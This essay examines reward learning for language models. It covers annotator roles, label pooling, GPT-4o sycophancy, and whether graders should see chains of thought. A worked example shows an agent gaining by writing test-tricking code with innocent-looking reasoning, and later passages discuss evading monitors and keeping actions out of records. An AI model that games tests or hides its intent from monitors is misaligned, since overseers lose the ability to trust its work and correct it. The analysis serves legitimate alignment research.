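The role changes what engineers should do with the same labels. Suppose five annotators judge a factual claim, and each is independently right 70% of the time. Their majority vote is right 84% of the time, so pooling the labels improves accuracy. Now suppose 70% of a community finds a phrase offensive, and the engineers ask five random members. A majority of the five will call it offensive 84% of the time, and a majority of a large panel almost always will. Here, majority voting exaggerates how widely the community agrees. Coyne therefore recommends keeping the percentages when the aim is to learn what a community thinks.

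Coyne finds that both of the 2022 pipelines mixed incompatible roles. OpenAI chose annotators who agreed with its researchers, but it also asked applicants how well they could recognise speech that different groups find sensitive, which would make sense if it wanted independent evidence. Anthropic trusted its annotators' own reading of "harmless" but discussed hard cases with them in a Slack channel, which made their judgments less independent, though Coyne allows that this may have been necessary in practice. He calls these minor cases.

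Vague instructions cause a similar problem within the data. OpenAI told annotators to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". One annotator might judge this by company policy, another by their own views and a third by most people's views, so the reward model would learn a blend of all three. In the theorists' terms, the role annotators think they are playing is hidden context. Coyne suggests this may partly explain why annotators so often disagree.

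If a company's staff correct annotators and remove those who disagree, but the company claims that independent experts or a representative public made its decisions, the company may also seem less responsible for harm than it is.

Coyne classifies pipelines by how their builders described and justified them, mostly in research papers from 2019 to 2024. He does not measure whether giving annotators a clearer role would change their labels, though he calls for such experiments. His argument still matters for the theory because the choice of role determines whether a given theorem describes a fault. If annotators stand in for the designers, the Borda result is a nuisance that better instructions might reduce, but if they have authority, then a voting rule nobody chose, Borda count, is settling public questions.

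Coyne's remedy is to give each quality its own pipeline, with the annotators, instructions and pooling that suit it. He concedes that this leaves open how to weight the pipelines when their results conflict, and notes that a single reward signal already contains some such weighting. OpenAI got this weighting wrong with GPT-4o. The company let user ratings work against its primary signal, released the model because users liked it, and then concluded that interpreting user feedback correctly was its own responsibility. User ratings were therefore evidence that OpenAI could overrule, but the combined reward had given them more influence than the company wanted. Coyne leaves open whether mistakes about roles help to explain sycophancy.

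### What a grader is allowed to see

An annotator comparing two chat replies in 2022 saw each reply in full, even if they lacked the time to check its claims. An agent that writes software produces far more than a person can read. OpenAI considers it impractical, and perhaps impossible, for a human to review more than 10,000 lines of complex code written by a better programmer. An AI grader can read the entire transcript, including the commands an agent typed. In the terminal example, it would see the suffix that discards error messages, even though the log showed nothing, and could penalise the assistant for using it. A grader that reads only the final reply would be in the same position as the original annotator.

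OpenAI wants to withhold one part of the record from graders. This is the chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that current reasoning models write before they act or answer. After its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI proposed new safeguards in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI's guidelines advise developers to stop automated graders from seeing the chain of thought, so that models do not learn to evade the monitors that read it.

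For example, an agent can either try to solve a programming problem honestly or write code that tricks the tests. An honest attempt succeeds 60% of the time, and a real solution is worth 10. A trick always passes the tests but is worth 0. The grader reads the code but cannot always recognise a trick, so it gives any passing solution a 20% chance of being one and values it at 8. Honest work therefore earns $0.6 \times 8 = 4.8$ on average and tricks earn 8, whatever the agent wrote in its reasoning.

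If the grader can also read the agent's reasoning, an agent that openly plans a trick earns 0. When the reasoning looks innocent, the grader's suspicion falls to 10%, so passing solutions look worth 9. Honest work now earns 5.4, but an agent that uses the trick and writes innocent reasoning earns 9. If training finds that combination, it will reward the deception more than it rewarded the plain trick, and the engineers will also lose the written evidence. Showing the grader more makes matters worse here because the agent can freely write any reasoning it likes. Lang and colleagues' theorem on partial observation still describes the failure, since the grader now overestimates the agent by 9 instead of 8. Their advice to let evaluators see more assumes that the extra information is hard to fake.

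The drawback of keeping the reasoning out of the reward is that, in the first version, the trick still earns more than honest work, so training still favours it. The benefit is that a separate monitor can read the plan, and the engineers can then repair the tests or the training data. If they instead cut the reward each time the monitor found a plan to use the trick, they would be grading the reasoning after all. Consistent with this, the September guidelines recommend cleaning up the training tasks and tuning graders to penalise models that try to exploit their tests, alongside the rule about reasoning.

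OpenAI's own training had not always followed this guideline. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* that some training runs for released models had accidentally graded chains of thought, despite its policy against this. The affected models were GPT-5.4 Thinking, GPT-5.3 mini, GPT-5.4 mini, and the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4. OpenAI found no clear loss in how well monitors could read the models' reasoning, but said it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research mostly agreed with the analysis, and also reported that Anthropic had exposed chains of thought in 8% of the reinforcement-learning episodes for Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

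Unlike graders, monitors read the reasoning. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that the company monitors its most advanced models in most internal and external settings, including every internal use that involves tools, and that it treats a model as easier to monitor if the model puts an intention to cheat into words. The September guidelines also recommend storing agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them. In the theory's terms, secure storage prevents an agent from changing the observation afterward, but it does not recover a message that the agent kept the computer from recording.

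### Small worlds and large models

A sceptic could object that the theorems have little to do with language models. The proofs assume that the states can be listed, that the reward can take any value in each state, and often that the supply of comparisons is unlimited. A chatbot's reward model is often trained on only one comparison per prompt, and it has to guess the reward for nearly every possible answer.

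The objection is strongest against the guarantees. The theorem that comparisons of fragments determine a reward gives little assurance when almost none of the possible pairs of answers have been compared. Worst-case theorems are also weak evidence about what usually happens. The objection is weakest against results that remain true with unlimited data. If users prefer flattery to candour, unlimited ratings from them lead to a reward that favours flattery, and a limited number give a noisier estimate of the same reward. A network might happen to generalise better, but its developers would need evidence for that.

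In *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, Skalse responds to a related objection, that reinforcement learning is outdated now that language models exist. He agrees that reward optimisation is not essential to today's language models, because supervised training or prompting alone can produce similar results. But he argues that while supervised learning on strong players' games can produce a chess program that plays as well as they do, or slightly better by combining their strengths, inventing new strategies and far surpassing human players requires something like a reward to maximise. He expects the same in other fields once people want AI systems to do more than automate what humans already know how to do. He adds that his theory is about pursuing a goal through a series of decisions, whatever algorithm a developer uses. He compares it with game theory, which helps to explain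 conflicts between people who have never calculated an equilibrium.

Part of this forecast has already come true. The o3 and o4-mini system card describes models that learned to reason through reinforcement learning, and OpenAI now proposes written safety documentation before any frontier training run of that kind continues. But the reply shows only that the choice of reward matters, not that a theorem about a small world will hold in a large one, which is what the sceptic disputes. People are also poor judges in the setting Skalse has in mind, for the reason OpenAI gives about long programs, so developers will have more reason to replace human comparisons with tests and graders. The theorems about optimising an imperfect reward would still apply there, but those about Bradley–Terry choices would matter only where someone still learns a reward from comparisons.

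The theorists' use of the companies' work is easier to trace than the companies' use of the theory. Siththaranjan and colleagues used Anthropic's data, and Knox and colleagues reinterpreted the training of InstructGPT and ChatGPT. OpenAI's long account of the GPT-4o episode cites no reward-learning theorem, although its explanation fits the theory of misspecified feedback. Gao and colleagues were measuring the overoptimisation of imperfect rewards at OpenAI by 2022, but their experiments did not depend on the theorems. An engineer can discover that users reward flattery without having read a proof, so similar conclusions are poor evidence that the theory influenced the companies.

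Even with the right reward, an agent may learn to pursue something else, a problem that Skalse's programme sets aside. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, recall an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of seeking the coin.
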